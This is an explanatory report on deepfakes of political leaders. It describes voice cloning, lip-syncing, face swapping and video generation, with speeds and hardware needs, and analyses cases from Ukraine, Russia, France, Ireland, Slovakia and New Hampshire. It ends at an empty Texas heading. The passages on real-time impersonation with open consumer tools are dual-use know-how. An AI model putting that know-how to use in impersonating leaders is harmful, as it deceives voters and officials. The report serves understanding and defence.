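# Deepfakes of political leaders in crises and elections: detection, verification and public response

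## What is a fabricated appearance of a leader, and how is it made?

A fabricated appearance is a forgery that presents a political leader as speaking or being present when the leader was not. It can be a recording or a live performance, and the people behind it pass it off as real to change what the public or other officials believe. Most current examples are deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In 2022, a deepfake showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a test set for software that detects generated political video, describes later fakes in which Moldova's president resigned and an Irish candidate withdrew.

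The word "deepfake" dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted intimate content fabricated with face-swapping software, without the consent of the people shown. That origin still influences how academics use the word. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) reviewed 826 papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. About 95% of those definitions involved replacing one person's identity with another's, and about 95% involved an intent to deceive. Neither element fits politics very well, because a phone call with a cloned voice involves no face swap, and many political deepfakes are jokes that nobody expects to fool anyone.

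### Four situations

The cases differ in who the target is and who could expose the fake. All of them use an invented country, Velmark, and its invented president, Adela Korvin.

Two days before a vote on an armistice, a ninety-second video spreads that shows Korvin at her usual lectern, ordering the army to withdraw. She gave no such order. The video is a recorded fake of a living leader, so Korvin can deny it within the hour, and the file remains available for anyone to examine.

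Suppose the defence minister of a neighbouring state takes a video call from someone with Korvin's face and voice, who asks about troop positions and reacts sensibly to the answers. This is a live impersonation, a fabricated appearance that responds in real time. Its audience may be just one person. If nobody records the call, the only chance to catch the impostor is during the call.

Or Korvin has a stroke and drops out of sight. After six weeks her office publishes a New Year greeting that software has generated from her old speeches. When a leader is dead or unseen, the forgers may well be the leader's own staff, and there is nobody in a position to issue a denial. What outsiders want is proof of life, meaning evidence that she is alive, present and able to act at a given date. (Some fakes of the dead hide nothing about the death. Deepfakes of Suharto, Indonesia's late dictator, circulated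 before the country's 2024 vote, as Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues mention in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026).)

In the remaining situation, someone calls a genuine recording fake. A dinner guest films Korvin accepting an envelope of cash, and her spokesman says the video was made with AI. Korvin gains the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes are common. People can also make this accusation by honest mistake. If Korvin had recovered and recorded her own New Year greeting, many people would have sincerely suspected that it was made with AI.

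Detector results and provenance records are two kinds of technical evidence in these disputes. A detector is software that scores how likely a clip is to be generated or altered and flags clips that score above a set threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that it wrongly flags. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random fake above a random real clip, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Previously published detectors had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.78 on CivicBench. Provenance, a verifiable record of a recording's origin and edits, helps authenticate genuine recordings. Content Credentials (C2PA) is an open standard for attaching a cryptographically signed provenance record to a media file. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound that software can later read, for example to show that an AI tool made it. Governments and campaigns can also address the public,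 either by prebunking (warning people about a specific falsehood or technique before they encounter it) or by debunking (correcting it afterwards).

### How the voice and the picture are made

By late 2026, voice cloning, face swapping and animating a still portrait all ran in real time on hardware an individual could buy, but generating video from a text prompt did not.

A voice clone is synthetic speech built to sound like a particular person. It is made from a short recording of that person and a script. One network reduces the recording to a compact description of the speaker, a second uses that description and the script to predict a sequence of sound codes, and a decoder turns the codes into speech. Cloning from a few seconds of audio has been possible for some years, but according to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), open models now let users make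 the best-quality clones on their own computers. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a freely licensed model that needs three seconds of speech, and hours of speech by any head of government are available online.

The smallest of these systems no longer need a graphics card. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) ran their open model in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air. The first sound arrived in under 0.8 seconds on the phone and under 0.45 seconds on the laptop. On an automatic measure of likeness to the reference recording, the model's clones scored 81.2 out of 100, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. The comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favour because its developers rewarded it during training for scoring well on the same measure. A high score also does not show that a clone would deceive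 a longtime colleague of the speaker.

Voice conversion avoids the need to type a script, which is awkward in conversation. An actor speaks, and software changes the actor's voice into the target's while keeping the words. *X-VC* (2026) presents a version that works while the actor is still talking.

Lip-syncing begins with a real video of the leader. *EfficientSync* (2026) defines the task as replacing the mouth region to match new audio while leaving the background and the pose of the upper face unchanged. *UniSync* (2026) distinguishes systems that mask the mouth in each frame and fill in only that patch from those that process the whole frame. The forger needs suitable footage and a soundtrack, usually a voice clone. Because the lectern, the flag and the hands are all authentic, little besides the mouth and the voice can reveal the fake. But the original video still exists somewhere,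 and a fact-checker who finds it has near-conclusive evidence of the forgery. *Lip Forcing* (2026) reports speeds of up to 31 frames a second, enough for live video, achieved by training a small model to imitate a large one in two processing steps.

A related method needs only one still picture. Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026), in *AVTR-1*, released an open system that takes in the audio from both sides of a conversation and predicts, for each frame, 42 numbers describing the turn of the head and the movement of the brows, eyes and mouth. A renderer applies these to the portrait. The system runs in real time on consumer graphics cards. Its speech comes from a separate voice agent, a program that interprets what the other party says and composes the reply, so there is no human performer behind the face on the call.

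Face swapping needs a picture of the leader's face and a video of a performer. The software puts the leader's identity onto the performer and keeps the performer's expression, gaze, pose and lighting, so the performer also has to supply a plausible build, manner and room. Training such a model is difficult because no two people have ever been filmed making exactly the same movements. Developers therefore take a real video of one person, paste a second person's face onto it with an older tool, and train the new model to restore the first face, using the original video as the correct result.

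Speed was the weak point until recently. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured an earlier model at roughly 1.3 frames a second and found that it spent most of its computation on background that didn't need to change. Their model processes only the area around the face and uses only a short stretch of its own earlier output. It reaches 20 frames a second on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, and remains stable on videos up to ten minutes long. That is a little below television standard but probably good enough for a video call, where people tolerate lower quality. The model works in short chunks, so there is also some delay that the frame rate doesn't include.

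Generating video from a text prompt requires no footage. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until what remains matches the written description. This is the slow method. With *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), an open model that produces picture and sound together, a five-second clip took 955 seconds on an RTX 4090. A streamlined version took 235 seconds, or 47 for each second of video. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 28 frames a second, but on a B200, a data-centre chip, and its better-looking model needed eight of these chips.

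A text prompt also doesn't determine whose voice the model generates. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows how to copy a chosen voice using a small addition to an existing model and a short reference recording. Commercial video services mark their output and block many requests for real politicians. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that open models run on one consumer graphics card and that their output carries no mark a detector could rely on.

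A fake can succeed without any of this. A cheapfake, or shallowfake, is a misleading edit made with ordinary tools. Someone might splice two answers together, crop out the person a leader was replying to, or retouch a photograph. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, warn that such edits can be as persuasive as deepfakes and that work on detection often overlooks them. They also warn that if platforms label only AI-generated content, users may assume an unlabelled clip is true, even when someone has edited it to mislead.

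### How delivery lends authority

A fake also has to reach people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an analysis of cases from the 2024 elections, treats distribution as the real bottleneck, because AI has made fakes cheaper to produce but not cheaper to spread. That seems right for mass audiences, but it hardly applies to a call to one minister, where the caller needs only a telephone number to reach the target.

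Most ways of delivering a fabricated clip rely on an audience and trust that someone else has built. An intruder who breaks into a broadcaster's website or news ticker can put the clip where viewers already look for presidential addresses, and viewers then judge it by the channel it appears on. An imitation news bulletin achieves some of the same effect without a break-in by copying the logo, the studio and perhaps the presenter. It can also include an introduction explaining when and why the leader supposedly spoke, which a clip alone lacks.

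Poor quality helps a forger pass off a fake as a leaked recording, because people expect muffled sound from a hidden microphone. The supposed secrecy also explains why no other outlet has the story, and the forger needs only a voice clone. A fake direct call relies more on rank and courtesy. An aide has arranged the call, the right name appears on the screen, and few officials want to ask a president to prove her identity.

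When a campaign posts a deepfake from its own account, the sender is genuine and only the content is fabricated, so checking who posted the clip does not help. The OECD incident monitor entry *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee has used deepfake ads that misrepresent opponents. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, give examples from both parties. In the New York mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's team issued realistic fakes, some smearing Zohran Mamdani and some showing Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. The White House has posted fakes of Donald Trump as a Jedi and as Superman.

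### How common they are

The best-known collection is the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which a team at Purdue University began compiling in June 2023 and which includes cases going back to 2017. According to Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, it covers images and videos, including cheapfakes, about prominent political figures or important social issues and events. Coders record who posted each item, whom it targets, how many people viewed and shared it, whether the poster presented it as real, its apparent purpose, and any harm reported in the news. The database also includes some authentic items that people wrongly claimed were fake.

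Few of the entries resemble Korvin at her lectern. Cakiroglu and colleagues read 3,053 reports from the database and kept 1,059 videos that had a summary and were coded as "deepfake" or "uncertain". About 39% of these videos showed a civic scene such as a speech, press briefing, debate or protest, and about 65% of those scenes were speeches. Speeches were therefore roughly a quarter of all the videos (0.39 × 0.65 ≈ 0.25), or some 270. The rest were mostly satire or fantasy, with politicians dancing or starring in films.

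The quarter is uncertain. The researchers used keyword rules to assign the scenes, and the rules agreed with their hand checks of 60 videos 78% of the time. They corrected for the errors, but with so few videos checked, the 39% could still be off by ten points either way. A video that shows a speech can also be an obvious joke. Among 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, Wack and colleagues classed 78.3% as unrealistic, 10.1% as realistic and flattering, and 11.6% as realistic and hostile, the type most people have in mind when they worry about deepfakes. The new generators were no more likely than traditional editing to have produced this hostile type.

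Deepfakes are more often still images than videos. Postiglione and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes from the same election through the database, fact-checkers and news alerts. Of these, 169 were still images, 38 were videos and 24 were audio clips.

Schonauer (2026), in *Political Deepfakes Are Growing in Influence*, cites a Guardian report that the Purdue team had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language posts since the start of 2025. It is unclear from the raw total how much of the growth in catalogued posts comes from more fakes and how much from more diligent collecting.

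The database has a strong US bias, which its founders state openly. They began with American cases, searched mainly English-language posts and popular news sites, and followed links from one reported incident to the next. A fake that no journalist noticed is unlikely to be included. They also excluded audio-only items at the start, so the database contains few fake leaked recordings or telephone calls, the two formats that best suit a voice clone. The database can therefore be used to describe the kinds of political deepfake that attract attention in the United States, but not to estimate how common political deepfakes are worldwide or how common live impersonations are anywhere. Counts from other countries are scattered. The OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa and the college FAAP found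 at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images in Brazil between February and June 2026, before the official campaign had begun.

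## What happened when leaders were faked in wars and coups?

The best-documented fake of a wartime leader is the video of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering, which appeared on 16 March 2022, about three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It was discredited the same day. Since then, forgers have put a false emergency address by Vladimir Putin on Russian radio, reported a nonexistent coup in Paris, and made Ukrainian lawmakers appear to call for surrender. There is no good evidence that any of these fakes moved an army or brought down a government. However, none of the four combined the conditions that worry analysts most, so this record is less reassuring than it looks.

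### The Zelensky surrender video

On 2 March, two weeks before the clip appeared, Ukrainian officials posted an unusually specific warning on Facebook. They asked readers to imagine seeing Zelensky announce a surrender on television, and told them that such a video would be a deepfake. Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) credits the warning to the government's Center for Strategic Communication. *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (Holroyd and Olorunselu, 2022) quotes it from the page of the Land Forces, so more than one agency probably posted it. The officials described such fakes as "almost impossible to distinguish" from real videos, but the one that appeared was easy to identify as fake.

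On 16 March hackers broke into Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and ran text along the bottom of a live news broadcast. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a bulletin from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, the text was a fake message from Zelensky urging Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. It also claimed that he had wanted to take the Donbas, had failed and had fled Kyiv.

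The hackers also got into a news website. NPR's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reports that the clip appeared there briefly, while Wired mentions only a still from it. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* translates the channel's statement, which lists the ticker and the website as hacked. So the video probably never aired on television, although some outlets reported at the time that it had.

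The clip runs for about a minute and shows an oddly motionless Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The lip movements are passable, but the head is out of proportion to the body, and viewers quickly noticed that the accent was off. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called "Operational" shared the file, and DFRLab found that the file's metadata gave a creation time two hours before the upload. Someone may have made the fake hurriedly that day, but re-exporting an older video can also reset the creation time. Neither Wired nor NPR could establish who was behind the fake.

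Zelensky posted a video response minutes after Ukraine 24 announced the hack. He called the fake a childish provocation and said that only Russian soldiers should give up their arms. Meta, YouTube and Twitter then removed copies, though Twitter left up posts that shared the clip to expose it. By the time the platforms acted, one copy on Twitter had drawn more than 120,000 views. Meta and YouTube declined to tell Wired how they had found the video, while Twitter credited outside investigative reporting.

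The clip had a different reception on Russian networks. Users of VKontakte, a Russian counterpart to Facebook, spread both the ticker text and the video. Some Russian commenters speculated that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then regretted it. Anyone who accepted that theory could treat his denial as a change of mind, so even a fast and credible rebuttal would not have convinced them. It is unknown how many Russians believed the theory.

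### Why the video failed

Commentators often gave more than one reason for the failure. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on manipulated media, told Holroyd and Olorunselu that the clip was not very well made and that Ukraine had done a masterful job of prebunking and then rebutting it. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, who mentioned the unconvincing fake and Zelensky's ability to reply fast. The message itself was also implausible because, according to Ukraine 24's statement, nobody was going to give up while the Russian army was taking losses.

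Poor quality seems to have mattered less to the video's failure to persuade people than most of the coverage implied. It is the easiest explanation to accept because viewers could see and hear the flaws, but it doesn't account for the ticker. The ticker text had no face or voice to get wrong and ran on a real national channel, yet it doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone either.

The warning gave Ukrainians an explanation for the clip before they saw it, but a clip this crude might well have failed even without a warning. Zelensky was also unusually well placed to answer, because he was one of the most watched people in the world and could refute the claim that he had fled by filming himself at home.

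A second deepfake from the same day showed Putin announcing Russia's surrender and telling soldiers to go home. One copy passed 50,000 views, but Wired reports that people identified it as fake from the start. An absurd message may be enough to make a fake fail, but this clip circulated on Twitter among people who had just heard about the Zelensky fake and so had some warning.

All four explanations predict the same result, so the result doesn't support one over another. Isolating the warning's effect would require a second war, identical except that the public saw the same clip without being warned. Experimenters can approximate that comparison with volunteers. It is also unclear how completely the clip failed. Hetzner and Kahn wrote that it fooled nobody, but their evidence is public ridicule, not a survey of the soldiers it was aimed at.

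### Putin's emergency address

A more plausible fake followed on 5 June 2023, when hackers took over radio stations in Russia's Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, near the Ukrainian border. A voice that VOA (2023) described as very similar to Putin's announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions. According to the International Press Institute's *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine*, the speech declared martial law in those regions, told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia and declared full mobilisation across the country. Semafor and DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) report that the hackers also reached television.

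The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) calls the voice "likely" artificial. This caution is sensible, since a good impressionist is hard to rule out on radio. The Belgorod authorities called the address a deepfake.

The voice in this fake was good and the news was believable. The Zelensky clip was weak on both counts, which may have contributed to its failure. An Agence France-Presse report carried by ABS-CBN, *Russian radio stations hacked, played fake Putin message* (2023), mentions several reported incursion attempts and intense shelling in Belgorod at the time. A listener there who heard that the Ukrainians had crossed the border had good reason to take it seriously.

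MIR, one of the hijacked radio stations, said the intrusion lasted around 40 minutes. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the hack the same day and said that the authorities had regained control, and Putin did not need to appear. It is unknown how many people heard the broadcast or acted on it. There is no documented evacuation, though Russian officials would have had little reason to publicise one.

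The forgers also seem to have made a geographical mistake. They broadcast the speech in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov, but it ordered people to leave Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk. Only Belgorod is on both lists, so the order did not apply to many of the people who heard it. Perhaps the hackers used whatever stations they could get into. The mismatch may not have mattered to them if they wanted to cause confusion rather than an evacuation.

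### A coup in France

In December 2025 a teenager in Burkina Faso reached far more people without imitating a leader. His AI-generated video posed as breaking news from "Live 24", a French channel that does not exist. In it, a reporter stood in front of the Eiffel Tower, with police lights and a soldier behind her, and said that a colonel was leading a coup and that President Emmanuel Macron "may have been deposed". Macron never appears in the video, but a false report that a leader has lost power can serve the same purpose as a false resignation speech, and it requires no likeness or voice clone. The hedged wording probably helped too, because early reports of real coups are also hedged.

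The 17-year-old creator posted the clip on TikTok on 9 December and on Facebook shortly after. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025) reports more than 12 million views, Nordstrom (2025), for France 24, reports 13 million, and Nichol, in *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*, reports more than 16 million. An earlier coup video from the same account, which used the name of the real broadcaster RFI, had passed 3 million views. He told Agence France-Presse that he made fake news because it drew traffic, that he had also wanted to scare people, and that the scheme had earned him seven euros.

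On 14 December an African head of state, whom Macron has not named, messaged him to ask what was happening in France. This is the only documented effect on a person in power in any of the four cases. The leader was worried enough to ask, but he asked the person who could settle the matter immediately, so headlines that described him as fooled went a little too far.

Macron's staff reported the video to Facebook, which replied that it broke no rules. Macron then tried himself, thinking he had more leverage than most people, but also failed. He complained publicly on 16 December, a week after the video was first posted. The next morning it was still online, with a small label marking it as possibly digitally created or altered. The teenager deleted it a few hours later, only because French journalists had begun contacting him.

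In March 2022 Meta had quickly removed the Zelensky clip under its policy against misleading manipulated media. A later ruling helps explain the difference. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered another AI-generated clip, from the war between Israel and Iran, and held that removal required a risk of imminent physical harm or violence. A false order to troops in battle might meet that test, but a false bulletin about a country at peace probably would not. The Board still told Meta to do more about deceptive AI content, and was concerned by reports that the company labelled only part of what its own AI tools produced.

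### From presidents to lawmakers

By August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were circulating deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found the clips, and gen-ai.news summarised the finding in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The clips gathered around 130,000 views in two weeks, about as many as a single copy of the Zelensky fake drew on Twitter and a hundredth of the French coup video's audience. According to the summary, such clips can erode trust in what the same officials say later. That's possible, but the only number it gives is the view count, which doesn't measure trust.

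Faking a lawmaker rather than a president has advantages for a forger. Few viewers know what an ordinary member of parliament sounds like. A lone politician might really favour talks, whereas a president who had refused to leave his capital was unlikely to surrender by video. A lawmaker's denial also reaches fewer people than Zelensky's. But soldiers don't take orders from an ordinary lawmaker, so such a clip can at most make surrender seem a more common opinion than it is.

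Other fakes have impersonated officials of the same middle rank. Ukrinform's *Russian fake news* describes a deepfake in which Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, appears to say that only families with men in the armed forces will get heating. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, examined a deepfake in which the official Rostyslav Shurma appears to urge peace on Russia's terms. Its makers had left Russian phrases in the Ukrainian sentences.

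Some recent forgeries use invented people instead of real ones. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian campaigns present AI-generated characters as members of trusted groups. No real person can come forward to disown a video of an invented soldier. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, citing the detection company Sensity AI, counts more than 1,000 synthetic videos in one coordinated Russian effort. Both the centre and the news agency belong to a government at war, so their framing deserves some caution. In November 2026 the Financial Times found that Russian military units were using AI video to fake the capture of towns they did not hold, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). These campaigns aim to shape morale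 and impressions of who is winning, and they do not depend on a single decisive lie attributed to a leader.

| Fake | Channel | Reach | Time to denial | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky surrenders, March 2022 | Hacked ticker and website, Telegram, social media | Over 120,000 views for one copy on Twitter | Same day, minutes after the broadcaster announced the hack | Ridicule in Ukraine; some Russian commenters thought it real |
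| Putin declares martial law, June 2023 | Hacked radio and television in three regions | Unknown; around 40 minutes on one station | Same day, through a spokesman | None known |
| Coup in France, December 2025 | TikTok and Facebook | 12 to 16 million views | A week until Macron spoke publicly | A head of state asked Macron what was happening |
| Ukrainian lawmakers urge surrender, August 2026 | Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels | About 130,000 views in two weeks | Not reported | None known |

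### The scenarios analysts fear

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the danger of lies during "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make irreversible decisions. A lie that circulates during such a period can do damage even if everyone knows the truth a day later. Their standard example is the eve of an election. In a Foreign Affairs essay the same year, they imagined a video in which Israel's prime minister seems to reveal, in private, a plan for assassinations in Tehran.

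In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, Daniel Byman, Chongyang Gao, Chris Meserole and V.S. Subrahmanian describe how deepfakes could be used in war. The uses they foresee include falsifying a commander's orders, confusing the public and the armed forces, and lending legitimacy to a war or an uprising. They expect many attempts to fail but think states will try anyway.

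Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA, told Wired that the Zelensky fake could have caused a lot of confusion if it had been more professional and released early in a more successful Russian advance on Kyiv. Gregory worried about less famous and less trusted leaders, who cannot count on the world to notice their denials. In 2026 the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, called the delay between a fake and its correction "structural", according to Euromaidan Press. Fakes spread in seconds, and human fact-checkers respond hours or days later.

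Four conditions recur in these accounts: the leader cannot be reached, the forger controls an official channel, the order is plausible, and the people who receive it have only minutes to decide. Suppose Velmark is at war and President Korvin is on an aircraft with no secure connection. An intruder who controls her office's account posts a fake video of her ordering the garrison of a nearly surrounded town to withdraw, an order she might really give. The garrison's commander believes the last road out will close in ten minutes.

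No recorded case matches this. Four cases are also too few to show how often such a fake would work, even if they were a random sample of attempts. A method that succeeds 53% of the time will still fail four times in a row about once in twenty tries (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so four failures are compatible with a success rate of around half. The sample is also far from random, because a fake that the public laughs at gets into the news, while a government that acted on one might keep quiet about it.

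The cases offer some evidence about the separate conditions. Hackers controlled a trusted channel in 2022 and, more fully, in 2023, but that was not enough either time. Zelensky could still issue a denial through his own accounts, and Peskov could still use the state news agencies. A forger seems to need to block the channels that would carry a denial as well, which is much harder than hijacking one station.

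The Putin address and the French bulletin were the most plausible fakes. Coups had recently taken place in several countries in the region where the bulletin's creator lived, and the bulletin is the only fake here known to have prompted a president to check. This modestly supports the view that a believable message matters more than a convincing face. But the bulletin also had by far the largest audience, which made it more likely that a president would see it.

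The leader was reachable in all four cases. The closest example of an unreachable leader comes from Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021 and then released a video of a detained former minister saying he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader it had overthrown. His face and voice were distorted, and many journalists and citizens suspected a deepfake. Wired reported a year later that technical analysis had not settled the question, partly because the video was of low quality and the minister could not speak freely. A leader's absence therefore removes the quickest way to expose a fake, but it also makes people suspicious of whatever appears. In Gabon, many people doubted a video of their president, who was recovering from illness, shortly before a failed coup in January 2019.

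There is the least evidence about fakes that give people little time to check them. The fake Putin address came closest because it told people to leave at once, but a family in Belgorod could still try another station or phone a relative before leaving. Soldiers are better protected because orders to withdraw or surrender normally reach them through their commanders, and an officer who saw such an order on television would have good reason to call headquarters first. A forger trying to exploit a ten-minute window would probably do better to imitate headquarters on that call.

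## What happened when candidates were faked before a vote?

Elections create time pressure that most of the wartime fakes lacked, because voters can't take back a ballot. Fakes appeared in the last days before polling in Ireland, Slovakia and New Hampshire, and in Texas a Russian operation released its fakes the day after early voting opened. The targets in Ireland and New Hampshire won by far more votes than the fakes could plausibly have lost them. The Slovak target lost, but the popular claim that a deepfake decided that election is weak, though nobody can disprove it. The target in Texas won, and nobody knows whether the fakes lost him votes or gained him some.

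### Ireland, October 2025

On the evening of Tuesday 21 October, three days before Ireland elected a president, a fake bulletin from the national broadcaster RTÉ was circulating on Facebook, posted by an account called "RTÉ News AI". According to The Irish Times, an imitation of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, an independent backed by left-wing parties, had withdrawn. A synthetic Connolly confirmed this "with great regret", and someone in a fake crowd called "No, Catherine". An imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically.

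That last claim made the clip useful for voter suppression, because a Connolly supporter who believed it had no reason to vote on Friday. It was also the easiest part to doubt. A third candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, and his name stayed on the ballot. His real withdrawal made a second one easier to believe, but it also showed Irish voters that a withdrawal doesn't cancel an election.

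Press reports give very different audience figures for the fake. The withdrawal clip drew almost 30,000 views on Facebook, where users shared it nearly 200 times. The figure of more than 160,000 views covers the whole series of election videos linked to the hoax. Both figures may count the same person more than once, and the Facebook figure leaves out X, where the clip also drew tens of thousands of views, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*.

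Connolly called the video a fabrication on Wednesday and asked people to report it instead of sharing it. The Electoral Commission had already flagged it to the platforms through channels agreed before the campaign. Its head, Art O'Leary, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the clip "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The clip stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, and The Irish Times reports that Meta removed the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. If both accounts are right, the clip was up for most of that time after the commission had flagged it. A copy was still visible on X after Meta acted.

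Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes to 29% for Humphreys and 7% for Gavin, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. A poll published the week before the fake had the three on 38%, 20% and 5%, with many voters undecided. Among people who named one of the three, the shares were 60%, 32% and 8%, so Connolly did slightly better than the poll suggested. Turnout was 45.8%, 1.9 points higher than in 2018.

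Connolly won by roughly 490,000 votes, and that margin is better evidence of the clip's effect than the poll is. Even if each of the 30,000 Facebook views had come from a different one of her supporters who then stayed at home, she would have lost about a sixteenth of her lead. The fake could have kept some people from voting, but it had no realistic chance of changing the winner.

### Slovakia, September 2023

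Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording appeared on Facebook and Telegram. In it, voices resembling Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both immediately said the conversation never happened. Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse found signs that the recording was AI-generated.

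The timing made the denial harder to spread, because Slovakia has a campaign silence in the 48 hours before polls open. Politicians and the media are supposed to refrain from electioneering during that period, but anonymous accounts could ignore the rule. Using audio also helped the forger, because Meta's rules on manipulated media at the time covered faked video but not faked audio. No one has a reliable count of how many people heard the recording, partly because people shared the file on messaging apps.

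Šimečka's party came second with 18%. Smer won with 23%, and its leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators later called this the first election swung by a deepfake.

Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) dispute that description in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*. They argue that the Slovak electorate was already unusually receptive to pro-Russian messages, that trust in institutions was low, and that politicians were spreading disinformation well before the recording appeared. In a survey by the Bratislava think tank Globsec earlier in the election year, only 40% of Slovaks held Russia mainly responsible for the war in Ukraine, so a party with Fico's views already had plenty of potential voters. De Nadal and Jančárik object that the deepfake has drawn attention away from the conditions that made people willing to believe it, though they don't claim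 that the recording had no effect.

The vote count gives some support to those who doubt that the recording decided the election. Fico's party, Smer, finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Šimečka's. To account for that lead, the recording would have had to move some 74,000 voters directly from Šimečka's party to Smer, or keep about 148,000 of his voters at home. Even if his party had come first, Šimečka might not have governed, because no party was near a majority and a third party, Hlas, could choose which of the two to work with.

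Exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead on election night are poor evidence that the recording caused the party's defeat, though people who blame the recording sometimes cite them. Exit pollsters interviewed people who had just voted, two days after the recording came out, so the answers already included any effect it had. The gap between the exit polls and the result is more likely due to who agreed to talk to the pollsters.

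### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people answered phone calls that played a voice clone of Joe Biden. The voice used one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and advised Democrats to save their vote for November. This wrongly implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

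Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call. He had done paid work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call, and Kramer said he had acted alone to warn people about AI. He paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the audio. Carpenter told NBC News the job took less than 20 minutes. Kramer said he spent about $500 in total.

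The state's attorney general, John Formella, estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. The next day, his office told the public that the voice appeared artificial and that voters should disregard the message. That left a full day before the primary, but a news warning doesn't necessarily reach everyone who received the call.

The regulators' penalties were large compared with Kramer's costs. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for the false caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, however, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. He also denied impersonating a candidate, since Biden had not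 put his name on the ballot and the recording did not state Biden's name. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would treat the same call before an ordinary election.

Biden won as a write-in candidate with about 64% of the vote, more than 50,000 votes ahead of Phillips. At most 25,000 calls went out, so the robocall, like the Irish clip, could not have changed who won. Nobody has established how many people it kept at home.

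### Texas, September and October 2026

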